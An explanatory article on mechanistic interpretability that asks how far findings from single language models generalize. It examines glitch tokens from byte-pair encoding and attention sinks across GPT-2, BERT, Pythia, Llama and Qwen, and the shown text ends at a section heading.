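# Quirks of single neural network models mistaken for general mechanisms

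## Widely studied models and the scope of a finding

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs in terms of its weights, layers and internal vectors. Most of this work concerns language models, which learn to predict text, and much of it concerns the same few: OpenAI's GPT-2 small, Google's BERT, the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, and Meta's Llama. When researchers find a mechanism in one of these networks, they have to decide how many other networks the finding applies to.

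Networks that learn the same task can solve it in different ways, so an accurate description of one network may not apply to the others. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports this for small networks that learned group operations, which are rules for combining two elements into a third (addition on a clock face is a simple case). The researchers saw the full set of mechanisms only after they had looked at many more models. These results conflict with the universality hypothesis, a common working assumption that networks trained on the same task learn the same solution, which would make it enough to study one small network.

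A quirk is a property of one model, or of models sharing some component, that does not hold for trained networks in general. The scope of a finding is the set of models that researchers claim it holds for. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes the difficulty of generalizing from one model as a sampling problem. Someone who studies GPT-2 has a sample of one from the population of possible language models, and the field has not agreed on what a representative sample would be. The available models are also a poor sample, since most of them were built for some laboratory's research or commercial purposes.

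### How a transformer processes text

All the models above are transformers. Before a transformer processes text, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words or single bytes) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Most tokenizers get their list by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or the 256 possible byte values and repeatedly adds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the list is as long as the developers want. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, found that plain BPE used several entries for strings like "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they forbade merges between letters and punctuation. Their final vocabulary had 50,257 entries. Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model,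 and the procedure does not guarantee that the text used to build the vocabulary resembles the text the model later processes.

The model keeps a table with one row of $d$ numbers, called a token embedding, for each vocabulary entry. In GPT-2 small $d$ is 768, and in the 7-billion-parameter Llama it is 4,096. Attention (described below) ignores word order by itself, so the model also needs information about each token's position. GPT-2 has a second table, with one learned row for each of 1,024 positions, and adds the position row to the token row. BERT does the same and also adds a third vector that marks which of two input sentences a token belongs to. Llama, Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen use rotary encoding instead of a position table. It rotates the vectors inside each attention layer by an angle that grows with position, so that a comparison of two tokens depends on how far apart they are.

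The result of this first step is the start of the residual stream: one vector of $d$ numbers per token, to which every later layer adds its output. In most of these models a layer has two parts, applied in order:

$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)).$$

GPT-J and Pythia compute both parts from the same $x$ and add them together.

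Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head multiplies the vector of every token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Stack these for all tokens into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, let $d_h$ be the width of the head, and the output is, in the notation of *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024),

$$H = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V.$$

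The product $QK^{T}$ contains a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides the results by their sum, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values using these weights. In GPT-2 and similar models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, while in BERT it can draw on the whole text. Because the weights must add up to 1, a head still gives weight to some tokens when none of them are useful.

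The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It projects the token's vector to a larger width (four times $d$ in BERT), applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to $d$. Llama and Qwen use a gated version called SwiGLU, which computes two widened versions of the vector and multiplies them entry by entry before projecting back to $d$.

Normalization keeps the numbers that enter each part at a steady scale. The simplest form in use, RMSNorm, divides each entry by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies it by a learned factor $\mu_i$:

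$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \mu_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}.$$

With every $\mu_i$ equal to 1, the vector $(1,1,1,1)$ comes out unchanged, while $(100,1,1,1)$ comes out as roughly $(2,\,0.02,\,0.02,\,0.02)$, so one extreme entry shrinks all the others. LayerNorm, the older form that GPT-2 and Pythia use, subtracts the mean and then divides by the standard deviation. BERT follows the original transformer and normalizes after each addition, which rescales the stream itself each time. GPT-2, Llama and Qwen use pre-norm, which normalizes only the copy of the stream that goes into each part of a layer, as in the two layer formulas above. Nothing rescales the stream between layers, so a very large number that an early layer adds can stay there until the end.

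After the last layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by an output matrix with one column per vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the actual next token. GPT-2 reuses its embedding table as the output matrix. Pythia and Qwen have separate ones, in Pythia's case partly because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability easier. BERT is trained to fill in missing tokens instead of predicting the next one. Its training procedure picks 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask token, and has the model predict the originals from the text on both sides.

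Some recipes also use dropout, which sets a random fraction of the network's internal values to zero at each training step so that it cannot depend on any single value.

### The models and their settings

The settings below come from the papers that introduced each model: *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the GPT-2 paper (Radford and colleagues), *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) and *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023). The entry on Qwen's beginning-of-text token comes from the developers' documentation, *Key Concepts*. GPT-J appeared without a paper, so its row gives what Biderman and colleagues report. A dash means that the source paper does not state the setting.

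| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokenizer | Position encoding | Dropout | Training data | Beginning-of-text token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 110M, 340M | WordPiece, 30,000 entries | learned table | 0.1 | BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia | yes, a classification token |
| GPT-2 small | 2019 | 117M | byte-level BPE, 50,257 entries | learned table | — | WebText, 40 GB | — |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1,542M | as GPT-2 small | learned table | — | WebText, 40 GB | — |
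| GPT-J | 2021 | 6B | — | — | — | the Pile | — |
| Pythia | 2023 | 70M to 12B | BPE built on the Pile | rotary | 0 | the Pile, about 300 billion tokens | — |
| Llama (first version) | 2023 | 7B to 65B | BPE (SentencePiece) | rotary | — | public web text, code, books and papers, 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens | — |
| Qwen (first version) | 2023 | 1.8B to 14B | BPE, about 152,000 entries | rotary | — | web text, encyclopedias, books and code, up to 3 trillion tokens | none |

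WebText is the text of web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for popularity. The Pile is a public collection of English-language datasets. The GPT-2 paper lists 117M parameters for GPT-2 small, but Biderman and colleagues list 124M, and both numbers appear in the literature.

A name in the left column can cover several models built in different ways, as "Llama" does. *Llama 2* (2023) keeps most of the first version's design, including pre-norm, RMSNorm and rotary encoding, but uses a new mix of 2 trillion training tokens. Later versions have a completely different vocabulary. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) gives 128,000 entries for Llama 3.1 and 32,016 for CodeLlama, a coding model from the older line. A finding about odd vocabulary entries "in Llama" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the version. The first two generations of Qwen, by contrast,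 share a tokenizer, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024).

The table also shows how many things differ between any two models. GPT-2 small and the 160M Pythia have the same shape, 12 layers with a residual stream of 768 numbers, but they differ in tokenizer, training data, position encoding and the arrangement of attention and feed-forward layers. If a property appears in GPT-2 small but not in the Pythia model, shape can't be the reason, but any of the other differences could be. BERT's smaller version also has this shape, because Devlin and colleagues sized it to match GPT-2's predecessor, and like GPT-2, it uses a learned position table. Agreement between BERT and GPT-2 is therefore weaker evidence of generality than agreement between models with less in common.

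Researchers settled on these models for practical reasons. The models are small enough to run on modest hardware. Trott ran his experiments on 36 Pythia models on a 2022 Mac laptop, and Touvron and colleagues report that the 13B Llama needs only a single graphics processor. Anyone can download the weights, and shared software libraries load them in a few lines of code. These models also come with earlier results to build on. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small predicts which of two names comes next in a sentence and found 26 attention heads in 7 classes that do this. Researchers can test new methods against this known answer, which leads to more papers about GPT-2 small.

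None of these reasons has to do with whether the model is typical. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists what the field's equivalent of the fruit fly should offer: open code, low cost, resemblance to a broad range of systems, a training process that others can repeat on open data, and several copies trained from different random seeds. GPT-2 meets only some of these criteria. Biderman and colleagues, who built Pythia to fill part of the gap, complain that researchers often treat the GPT-Neo models, including GPT-J, as one consistent series, though the models differ in architecture, tokenizer and data. Pythia comes in eight sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order and each saved at 154 points in training. But it does not include repeated runs of the same recipe, which Biderman and colleagues estimated would have cost about 10 million dollars to do rigorously,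 with 25 seeds.

### Four scopes

A trained model results from a training recipe $R$ (architecture, data, tokenizer, optimizer and settings) and a random seed $s$, so we can write it as a pair $(R, s)$. The scope of a finding is a set of these pairs, and researchers usually claim one of four such sets.

The narrowest scope is one trained model, the pair $(R_0, s_0)$. Any claim that names particular heads has this scope. The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, as Trott points out, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in a second run of the same recipe. Wang and colleagues accurately name "GPT-2 small" in their title, but they also present the work as a step towards explaining larger models.

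A finding about a training recipe $R_0$ covers the models $(R_0, s)$ for every seed $s$, so it must still hold when the model is retrained from different random initial weights. For most models, nobody outside the developer can check this, because only one training run is public.

The next scope is models that share a component, meaning all pairs $(R, s)$ in which $R$ contains some component $c$, such as a tokenizer, a learned position table or softmax attention. This scope can be narrow or enormous depending on $c$, since nearly every current language model has softmax attention. It can also include models from different companies. According to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Llama 3 has a vocabulary based on the one for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Bai and colleagues started Qwen's from the same list, so a strange entry in that list could cause problems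 in both. Shared ancestry of this kind also means that agreement between two models is not always independent evidence.

The widest scope is trained networks in general, meaning every $R$ and every $s$. Nobody can test that directly, but researchers can collect models that differ in as many components as possible and see whether the finding persists.

Not everyone needs a finding to hold beyond the model studied. Trott considers the objection that interpretability might simply be the study of individual models, in which case generality doesn't matter, and a related objection that automated tools will soon map each new model from scratch. He replies that researchers do in practice look for mechanisms common to many networks, and that even a complete set of maps would leave open which models resemble each other and why. The first reply seems right about what researchers hope to find. On the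 second, much depends on how reliable the automated maps turn out to be and how easily they can be made. If they become very good, getting the scope of a finding wrong will matter less in practice.

### Two opposite errors

Mistaking a quirk for a general mechanism means claiming too wide a scope for a finding, an error that also occurs outside interpretability. Several groups had reported that removing duplicate documents from the training data improves language models. Biderman and colleagues trained all eight Pythia sizes twice, once on the Pile and once on a deduplicated copy, and found no clear benefit. They suggest that the earlier gains may mostly reflect the quality of the datasets in those studies. Their test held the architecture and the total number of training tokens fixed, so it is good evidence that the benefit depends on the data, though it covers only one dataset and one family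 of models.

The opposite error is to dismiss a general mechanism as a quirk, which tends to happen when someone looks for the wrong kind of match between models. Trott lists five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond, including what they do, where they are and when they form in training. He tracked attention heads that attend mainly to the preceding token, in nine seeds each of four small Pythia models. In the smallest, these heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. A researcher who found such a head in layer 3 of one seed but not in layer 3 of another would call it an accident of one training run, even though the second seed had these heads in layer 4 and they had formed at about the same point in training.

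## Glitch tokens and the tokenizer

A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that a model saw rarely or never in training and therefore handles erratically. In early 2023, people who asked ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front, got the word "distribute" back. Researchers have since found glitch tokens in dozens of language models. The cause is the same across models, but a given glitch token usually belongs to only one vocabulary, and some cause errors in only one trained model.

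### How a glitch token arises

Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, so byte-pair encoding can add an entry for a string that is common in the text used to build the tokenizer but missing from the model's training text. The entry stays in the vocabulary anyway.

A single odd document can add an entry to the vocabulary, because the procedure counts pairs without checking how many documents they come from. Outsiders can rarely trace an entry to its source, but the developers of StarCoder2, a family of open coding models, published the text used to build their tokenizer. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several of its long entries to one document that repeated a run-together "Lorem ipsum" passage to illustrate long variable names in Java. The entry " davidjl" in GPT-2's vocabulary may also have come from a single source. Willison (2023) connects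 it with a Reddit user who had made 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting.

Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, because it keeps both pieces when it merges them. GPT-2, for example, has an entry for " TheNitrome", a step on the way to the username " TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer picks the longer entry wherever it can, so the fragment hardly ever appears in training. Differences in text cleaning also leave some tokens with little or no training. In GPT-2 even the tab and carriage-return characters look untrained, which suggests to Land and Bartolo that OpenAI normalized its training text in a way that it does not normalize users' text.

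Training treats the two vectors of an unused entry $v$ differently. Take a model with separate embedding and output matrices. The embedding row of $v$ enters the computation only when $v$ is in the input, so its gradient is zero at every step. The row keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the optimizer applies weight decay, a small pull on the weights towards zero. The output row $w_v$ does get a gradient at every position, because the softmax compares all entries with one another. If $h$ is the final vector at some position, $p_v$ the probability the model gives to $v$, and $y$ the correct next token, the gradient of the loss $L$ is

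$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} = \left(p_v - [v = y]\right)h,$$

where the bracket equals 1 if $v$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. For an unused entry it is always 0, so every update subtracts a small multiple of $h$ from $w_v$. All unused rows therefore drift in roughly the same direction, away from the average $h$, and their scores become very low. When a user types such a token and asks the model to repeat it, the model starts from a vector that training never shaped and has to produce an output that training has pushed down at every step.

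### The discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across glitch tokens while developing a method for finding the prompt most likely to produce a target completion. The method ran gradient descent on token embeddings while keeping the result close to real tokens, and it depended on related tokens lying near each other. To check this, they grouped GPT's embeddings with k-means, which sorts points around a chosen number of centres, and looked up the token nearest to each centre. The same few strange strings came up in run after run, usually as the nearest tokens to the centres of clusters they did not belong to.

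Many of these tokens were among the closest to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 embeddings. The researchers guessed this after their first guess, that the tokens lay closest to the origin, proved wrong. In their list for GPT-J, the 28 nearest tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", are all between 0.062 and 0.064 from the centroid. Random vectors with thousands of components all have nearly the same length, so such a narrow band is about what one would expect if training had hardly moved these embeddings.

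Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable token. The model repeated the great majority correctly. They passed the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problem tokens. About 241 of these were "merely confused" cases such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". GPT-3 answered the other 133 or so with evasions ("I can't hear you"), unrelated words, other glitch tokens or insults. Some answers changed from one run to the next, which should not happen at temperature 0. The researchers guessed that several continuations had almost equal scores, so rounding errors determined which one the model picked.

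*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* offers the mismatch between vocabulary and training text as a partial explanation for glitch tokens. Many of the strings looked like they had been scraped from online shops, Reddit and game logs, which a curated training collection might well leave out. The post gives no good argument for why such tokens should gather near the centroid. In a comment, one reader pointed out that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and output. The position of a glitch token's vector in GPT-2 therefore comes from the output side of training, and the reader called the clustering result an artefact of how GPT-2 was trained.

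This claim about scope is only partly right, because GPT-J has separate embedding and unembedding matrices and the pattern near the centroid is very clear there too. Most likely, the pattern arises in GPT-2 because the unused rows receive shared updates, and in GPT-J because they receive none. Land and Bartolo confirmed the famous example, " SolidGoldMagikarp", as under-trained in GPT-J and in Microsoft's Phi-2, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer, but it was not among the tokens they confirmed in GPT-2 itself.

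### Finding glitch tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo wanted a search that works on any model with public weights. They first decode every vocabulary entry to text and tokenize that text again. If this does not return the original entry, the entry is unreachable, meaning that ordinary text can never produce it. They set aside unreachable entries and entries that hold only part of a character. They then compute an indicator for each remaining entry and test the most suspicious ones by prompting the model.

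The choice of indicator depends on whether the model shares its matrices. If they are separate, the length of the embedding row is enough, since an unused row stays short. Sharing breaks this indicator, because the output updates move the row at every step. For models with one matrix, Land and Bartolo instead use the common direction in which unused rows drift. They take a set $t_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of entries that are certainly unused, such as placeholders, average their output rows, and measure the cosine distance of every other row $w_i$ from the average:

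$$u_{\mathrm{ref}} = \frac{1}{|t_{\mathrm{ref}}|}\sum_{i \in t_{\mathrm{ref}}} w_i, \qquad C_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot u_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert u_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert}.$$

Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates and two placeholders have the rows $(-2, 4)$ and $(-4, 4)$. Their average is $(-3, 4)$, which has length 5. A candidate with the row $(-4, 3)$ also has length 5, and its dot product with the average is $12 + 12 = 24$. Its distance from the average is therefore $1 - 24/25 = 0.04$, which makes it a strong suspect. An ordinary token with the row $(4, 3)$ has a dot product of $-12 + 12 = 0$ and a distance of 1, so it is not a strong suspect.

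The indicators only rank the entries, so Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2%. They use three highly repetitive prompts that push the model to output the candidate, such as a long run of examples in which the output copies the input. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in all three prompts. They checked the procedure on OLMo v1.7, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, for which they could get the count of every token in the training data. The indicators tracked these counts over the whole range, from unused tokens to the most common ones. When they prompted the model with all 49,575 testable entries, they confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which the search through the top 2% had already found.

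The table gives their results for some of the models, with the share of the vocabulary worked out from their counts.

| Model | Tokenizer | Vocabulary | One shared matrix | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | own | 50,257 | yes | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 50,400 | no | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| Pythia (about 7B) | GPT-NeoX's, built on the Pile | 50,277 | no | 14 / 993 | 0.03% |
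| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 50,280 | no | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | own | 32,000 | no | 20 / 639 | 0.06% |
| Llama 2 70B | own | 32,000 | no | 32 / 639 | 0.10% |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's, extended | 128,256 | no | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Llama 3 70B | OpenAI's, extended | 128,256 | no | 462 / 2,540 | 0.36% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended | 151,646 | no | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |
| Gemma 2B (Google) | own | 256,000 | yes | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.23% |
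| Gemma 7B (Google) | own | 256,000 | yes | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |

These shares are lower bounds, because Land and Bartolo prompted with tokens outside the top 2% only for OLMo v1.7, where they found a few more failures. The bound for Qwen1.5 is probably loose, since more than four in five of the tested candidates failed and there is no reason to expect failures to stop exactly at the 2% cutoff.

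The most informative rows are Pythia and OLMo. They have nearly the same vocabulary, which EleutherAI built from the Pile for an earlier model, GPT-NeoX. Pythia was also trained on the Pile and has 14 confirmed glitch tokens, while OLMo was trained on other data and has 178. The models' training recipes differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but the difference in glitch tokens is what the mismatch explanation predicts.

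### What carries over from model to model

Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, and the gap between vocabulary and training exists wherever developers build the vocabulary separately from training the model. All the models they tested use byte-pair encoding, though. Land and Bartolo expect that Unigram, another way of building a vocabulary, could give quite different results because it leaves no merge fragments behind.

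Which tokens are affected depends on the tokenizer. The token " ForCanBeConverted", from the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, is under-trained in Qwen, Llama 3 and Stability AI's StableLM2, whose vocabularies are based on that one. Land and Bartolo used lists of such tokens to test models whose weights are not public, asking each model to reformat code that contained the suspect strings. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of the strings from their shared vocabulary. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary and new glitch tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat the strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which is consistent with a leak suggesting that Mistral had derived it from Llama 2.

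The embeddings of glitch tokens differ depending on how the model was trained. In OLMo v1.7, the embeddings of unused tokens are close to zero. In Pythia they are small but clearly above zero, because its training code applied weight decay only to the rows used at each step. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, and its embedding lengths did not work as an indicator of glitch tokens. A researcher who had examined only OLMo v1.7 might have concluded that all glitch tokens have near-zero embeddings, which is false for GPT-2, Pythia and the first OLMo.

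Models with the same tokenizer can have different glitch tokens. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 and found only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, which they describe as a similarity of 33.56%. They attribute the difference to model size. They give no formula for the percentage, but their detection results imply totals of about 2,300 glitch tokens for the smaller model and 2,200 for the larger. Dividing the common tokens by all tokens that fail in at least one of the two models gives 31%, which is close to their figure but doesn't match it. The common tokens make up nearly half of each model's own list.

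Li and colleagues also define glitch tokens very widely. They ask a model to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and give its length in characters, and they count a token as a glitch if the model fails any one of these tasks. This yields about a hundred times as many glitch tokens for the 7B Llama 2 as Land and Bartolo confirmed. One of Li and colleagues' examples is "wurden", a common German word that the 13B model repeated as "werden", another form of the same verb. That error may reflect how well the model copies German more than a missing training signal. Borderline tokens will pass in one model and fail in another, which lowers the overlap even if both models share the same severely under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo list " Mediabestanden" and " Portály" for both the 7B and the 70B Llama 2, although they picked their examples partly for similarity across models. The result of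 Li and colleagues is therefore good evidence that many token-level failures are specific to one trained model, but weak evidence about severely under-trained tokens.

Later work runs into the same difficulty. GlitchHunter, the detector that Li and colleagues built, links each token to its nearest neighbours in embedding space, splits the resulting graph into clusters, and prompts with a sample from each cluster. In their own tests it found 63% of the glitch tokens with hardly any false alarms. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, argue that detectors based on embedding patterns may not carry over to new architectures, and search for uncertainty in the model's output instead. For each token $t$ in a request to repeat it, they compute the entropy of the prediction,

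$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid t)\,\log P(v \mid t),$$

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many continuations. Computing it for the whole vocabulary would be slow, so GlitchMiner starts from one token, uses the gradient to estimate the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours, tests the eight most promising, and continues from the best of these. Across ten models, the first 1,000 candidates contained on average 612 true glitch tokens for GlitchMiner, 554 for Land and Bartolo's method and 41 for GlitchHunter. Wu and colleagues accept a token only if it fails to be repeated under three different prompts, so GlitchHunter's collapse probably owes a good deal to the change of definition. In all the model families they tested, glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal ones, which makes uncertainty a better candidate for a general symptom than any particular embedding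 pattern.

### Repairing glitch tokens from outside

These failures still occur. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Using the same three tasks as Li and colleagues, Tang and Qi's team count 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, or 17% of its vocabulary, and 15,878 in the 70B version. Three recent Qwen models with vocabularies of equal size have between 29,451 and 35,261. Between 15% and 29% of the tokens in these counts fail only the length task. The counts are large, and the bigger model has fewer glitch tokens in both the Llama and Gemma pairs, so they probably reflect general ability at spelling and counting as much as any flaw in the vocabulary.

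Earlier repair methods change the model. According to Tang and colleagues, GlitchProber (2024) corrects internal activations while the model runs, GlitchEdit (2026) rewrites the embeddings of the affected tokens, and GlitchCleaner (2026) adds a small trained module. Tang and colleagues don't change the weights, but change how the text reaches the model.

The obvious first fix is to delete the merge rule that creates a glitch token, so that the model receives its parts as separate tokens. This repaired 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it raised the total number of failures in both models. For example, the glitch token "rastructure" is also a step in building "Infrastructure". Without the rule, the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model failed on a word it had handled before.

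GlitchPatch avoids this by keeping every merge rule and replacing a glitch token only where it appears in the finished token sequence. For each glitch token, it lists sequences of normal tokens that spell out the same bytes, ranks them by how often their parts fail in test prompts, tests the best eight in full, and checks the winner on fresh prompts. Over ten models, this repaired 85% of the glitch tokens on average, compared with 71% for GlitchCleaner, the best of the earlier methods. The method leaves normal tokens unchanged, so it cannot make them worse. About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B have no alternative spelling, so GlitchPatch cannot repair them.

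The repair is also evidence about the cause, because it changes only the choice of vocabulary entries and leaves the weights and characters the same. If the model then handles the string, the fault lay with the original entry's learned vector and not with the model's ability to process the string. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", a single token in the model they show, which led it to describe a fort-building game. With a space after "fort", the model correctly described an icon library. However, each table of replacements works for only one model. Developers have to rebuild it whenever the weights or the tokenizer change, and the best way to split a token differs between models, since cutting one level deeper helped Qwen but hurt Llama.

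### Numbers as a test case

The tokenizer affects ordinary tokens too, most plainly numbers. Touvron and colleagues made Llama's first tokenizer split every number into single digits, and Bai and colleagues did the same for Qwen. OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has entries for numbers of up to three digits, and Llama 3's vocabulary reuses these entries.

When a model with three-digit tokens adds 482 and 371, it receives 482 as one token, whose embedding can already hold useful information about the number, such as its size or whether it is even. It writes the answer, 853, as one token too. A model with single-digit tokens receives 4, 8 and 2 as separate vectors, and later layers have to work out from their order that the 4 means four hundred. It also has to write the answer from left to right. The first digit is 8 rather than 7 because the tens, 8 + 7, carry over, so the model has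 to work out the carry before it writes any of the answer.

Three-digit tokens can make place value ambiguous in longer numbers. A tokenizer that splits digits into threes from the left turns 1234 into 123 and 4, and 12345 into 123 and 45. The token 123 stands for 1,230 in the first number and 12,300 in the second, so the model needs the number's length to determine the value of the first token.

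Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 has tokens for numbers of up to three digits. If researchers find attention heads in Llama 2 that gather the digits of a number, they should therefore expect the finding to hold at most for models with single-digit tokens. Likewise, a finding in Llama 3 that one position holds the whole value of a three-digit number applies at most to models with three-digit tokens. Neither finding shows how Llama models in general do arithmetic, and a researcher who found different mechanisms in the two models could easily attribute the difference to scale or training data rather than the tokenizer.

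Changing how a tokenizer splits numbers can create glitch tokens, as happened with StableLM2. Stability AI took OpenAI's vocabulary and added a rule that splits numbers into digits. Land and Bartolo found that the old multi-digit tokens were still in the vocabulary but had become untrained. The token for 482 is therefore an ordinary token in GPT-4 but an untrained one in StableLM2, although both models got it from the same vocabulary.

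The cleanest way to measure how much the number rule matters is to train two models with the same recipe, changing only that rule. Researchers can also learn something from a finished model, much as GlitchPatch does. Llama 3 also has tokens for single digits, so they can feed it 4, 8 and 2 in place of 482 and see whether the mechanism they found still operates. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because Llama 3 rarely saw three-digit numbers split into digits during training. The reverse test is impossible in Llama 2, which has no token for 482.

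## Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention whatever its meaning. Unlike glitch tokens, which differ from one vocabulary to the next, sinks appear in nearly every language model examined. Researchers described them in GPT-2 and BERT in 2019, and later found them in Pythia, Llama and many others. Researchers have since trained models without sinks that perform about as well.

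### Why softmax produces sinks

Because softmax weights add up to 1, a head cannot give zero weight to everything. Take a head that copies information about numbers: if an earlier token is a number, the head adds something about it to the current token's vector. The text is "Yesterday it rained", with three tokens, and the head is processing "rained". To keep the arithmetic short, let the values have two coordinates:

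$$v_1 = (0,0), \qquad v_2 = (3,0), \qquad v_3 = (0,3).$$

The text contains no number, so the head should output something close to $(0,0)$. Without a sink, all three tokens get a score of 0 and a weight of $1/3$, so the head outputs $(1,1)$ and changes the vector of "rained" although it had nothing to copy.

Now suppose the first token always gets a score of 5. Its weight is $e^5/(e^5+1+1) \approx 0.987$, the other two tokens get about 0.007 each, and the output is about $(0.02, 0.02)$. If the second token were "12", with a score of 10, it would get a weight of 0.993 and the output would be about $(2.98, 0)$. The first token's score acts as a threshold, so only tokens that score well above 5 have much effect on the output.

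In real models, the first token's value vector is short but not zero. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured this in Llama 3 8B. The first token's key is also short, but it gets a high attention score because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens.

### How the apparent scope grew

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues recorded the attention of all 144 heads in the smaller BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. BERT's input contains a separator token after each of its two text segments. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators, compared with the roughly 1/64 they would have received if attention had been spread evenly.

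Clark and colleagues suggested that a head in BERT attends to separators as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, when its usual function does not apply. In head 10 of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns attend mostly to a separator. They also calculated that from layer 5 onwards, where attention to separators becomes high, changing it slightly would have very little effect on BERT's loss. If separators instead collected a summary of the text for other heads to read, a head processing a separator should attend broadly to the text, but more than 90% of its attention went to separators.

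A second BERT, trained on lower-cased text, showed a similar pattern, which Clark and colleagues took as evidence that the pattern was not an accident of training. But the two models were built and trained in nearly the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of model. Clark and colleagues also offered an explanation specific to BERT, namely that its separators are always present and never masked during training.

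Vig and Belinkov had already described the same behaviour in a transformer language model in 2019, under the name "null attention", as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* A researcher who looked in such a model for BERT's exact pattern, heavy attention to a separator between two segments, would probably have concluded that it was a quirk of BERT.

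The first-token version became widely known through *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). Xiao, Tian and colleagues wanted to run language models on endless text while keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, but only 5.40 with the first four tokens of the text and the latest 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised the perplexity only to 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content.

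Xiao and colleagues suggested that the sink falls on the first token because tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones, which makes the first token the only one that all the others can attend to. BERT has no such restriction, which would explain why its sinks can appear on separators in the middle or at the end of the text.

The effect of dropping the first tokens varied greatly between models. Keeping the first four tokens reduced perplexity from 3,360 to 9.59 in Llama 2 7B and from 460 to 15.0 in MosaicML's MPT-7B. Perplexity fell only from 17.9 to 12.1 in the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-7B, and from 21.6 to 12.1 in Pythia 12B. All four models depend on their first tokens, but someone who had tested only Falcon could have mistaken the effect for an ordinary loss of context.

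### Measuring sinks

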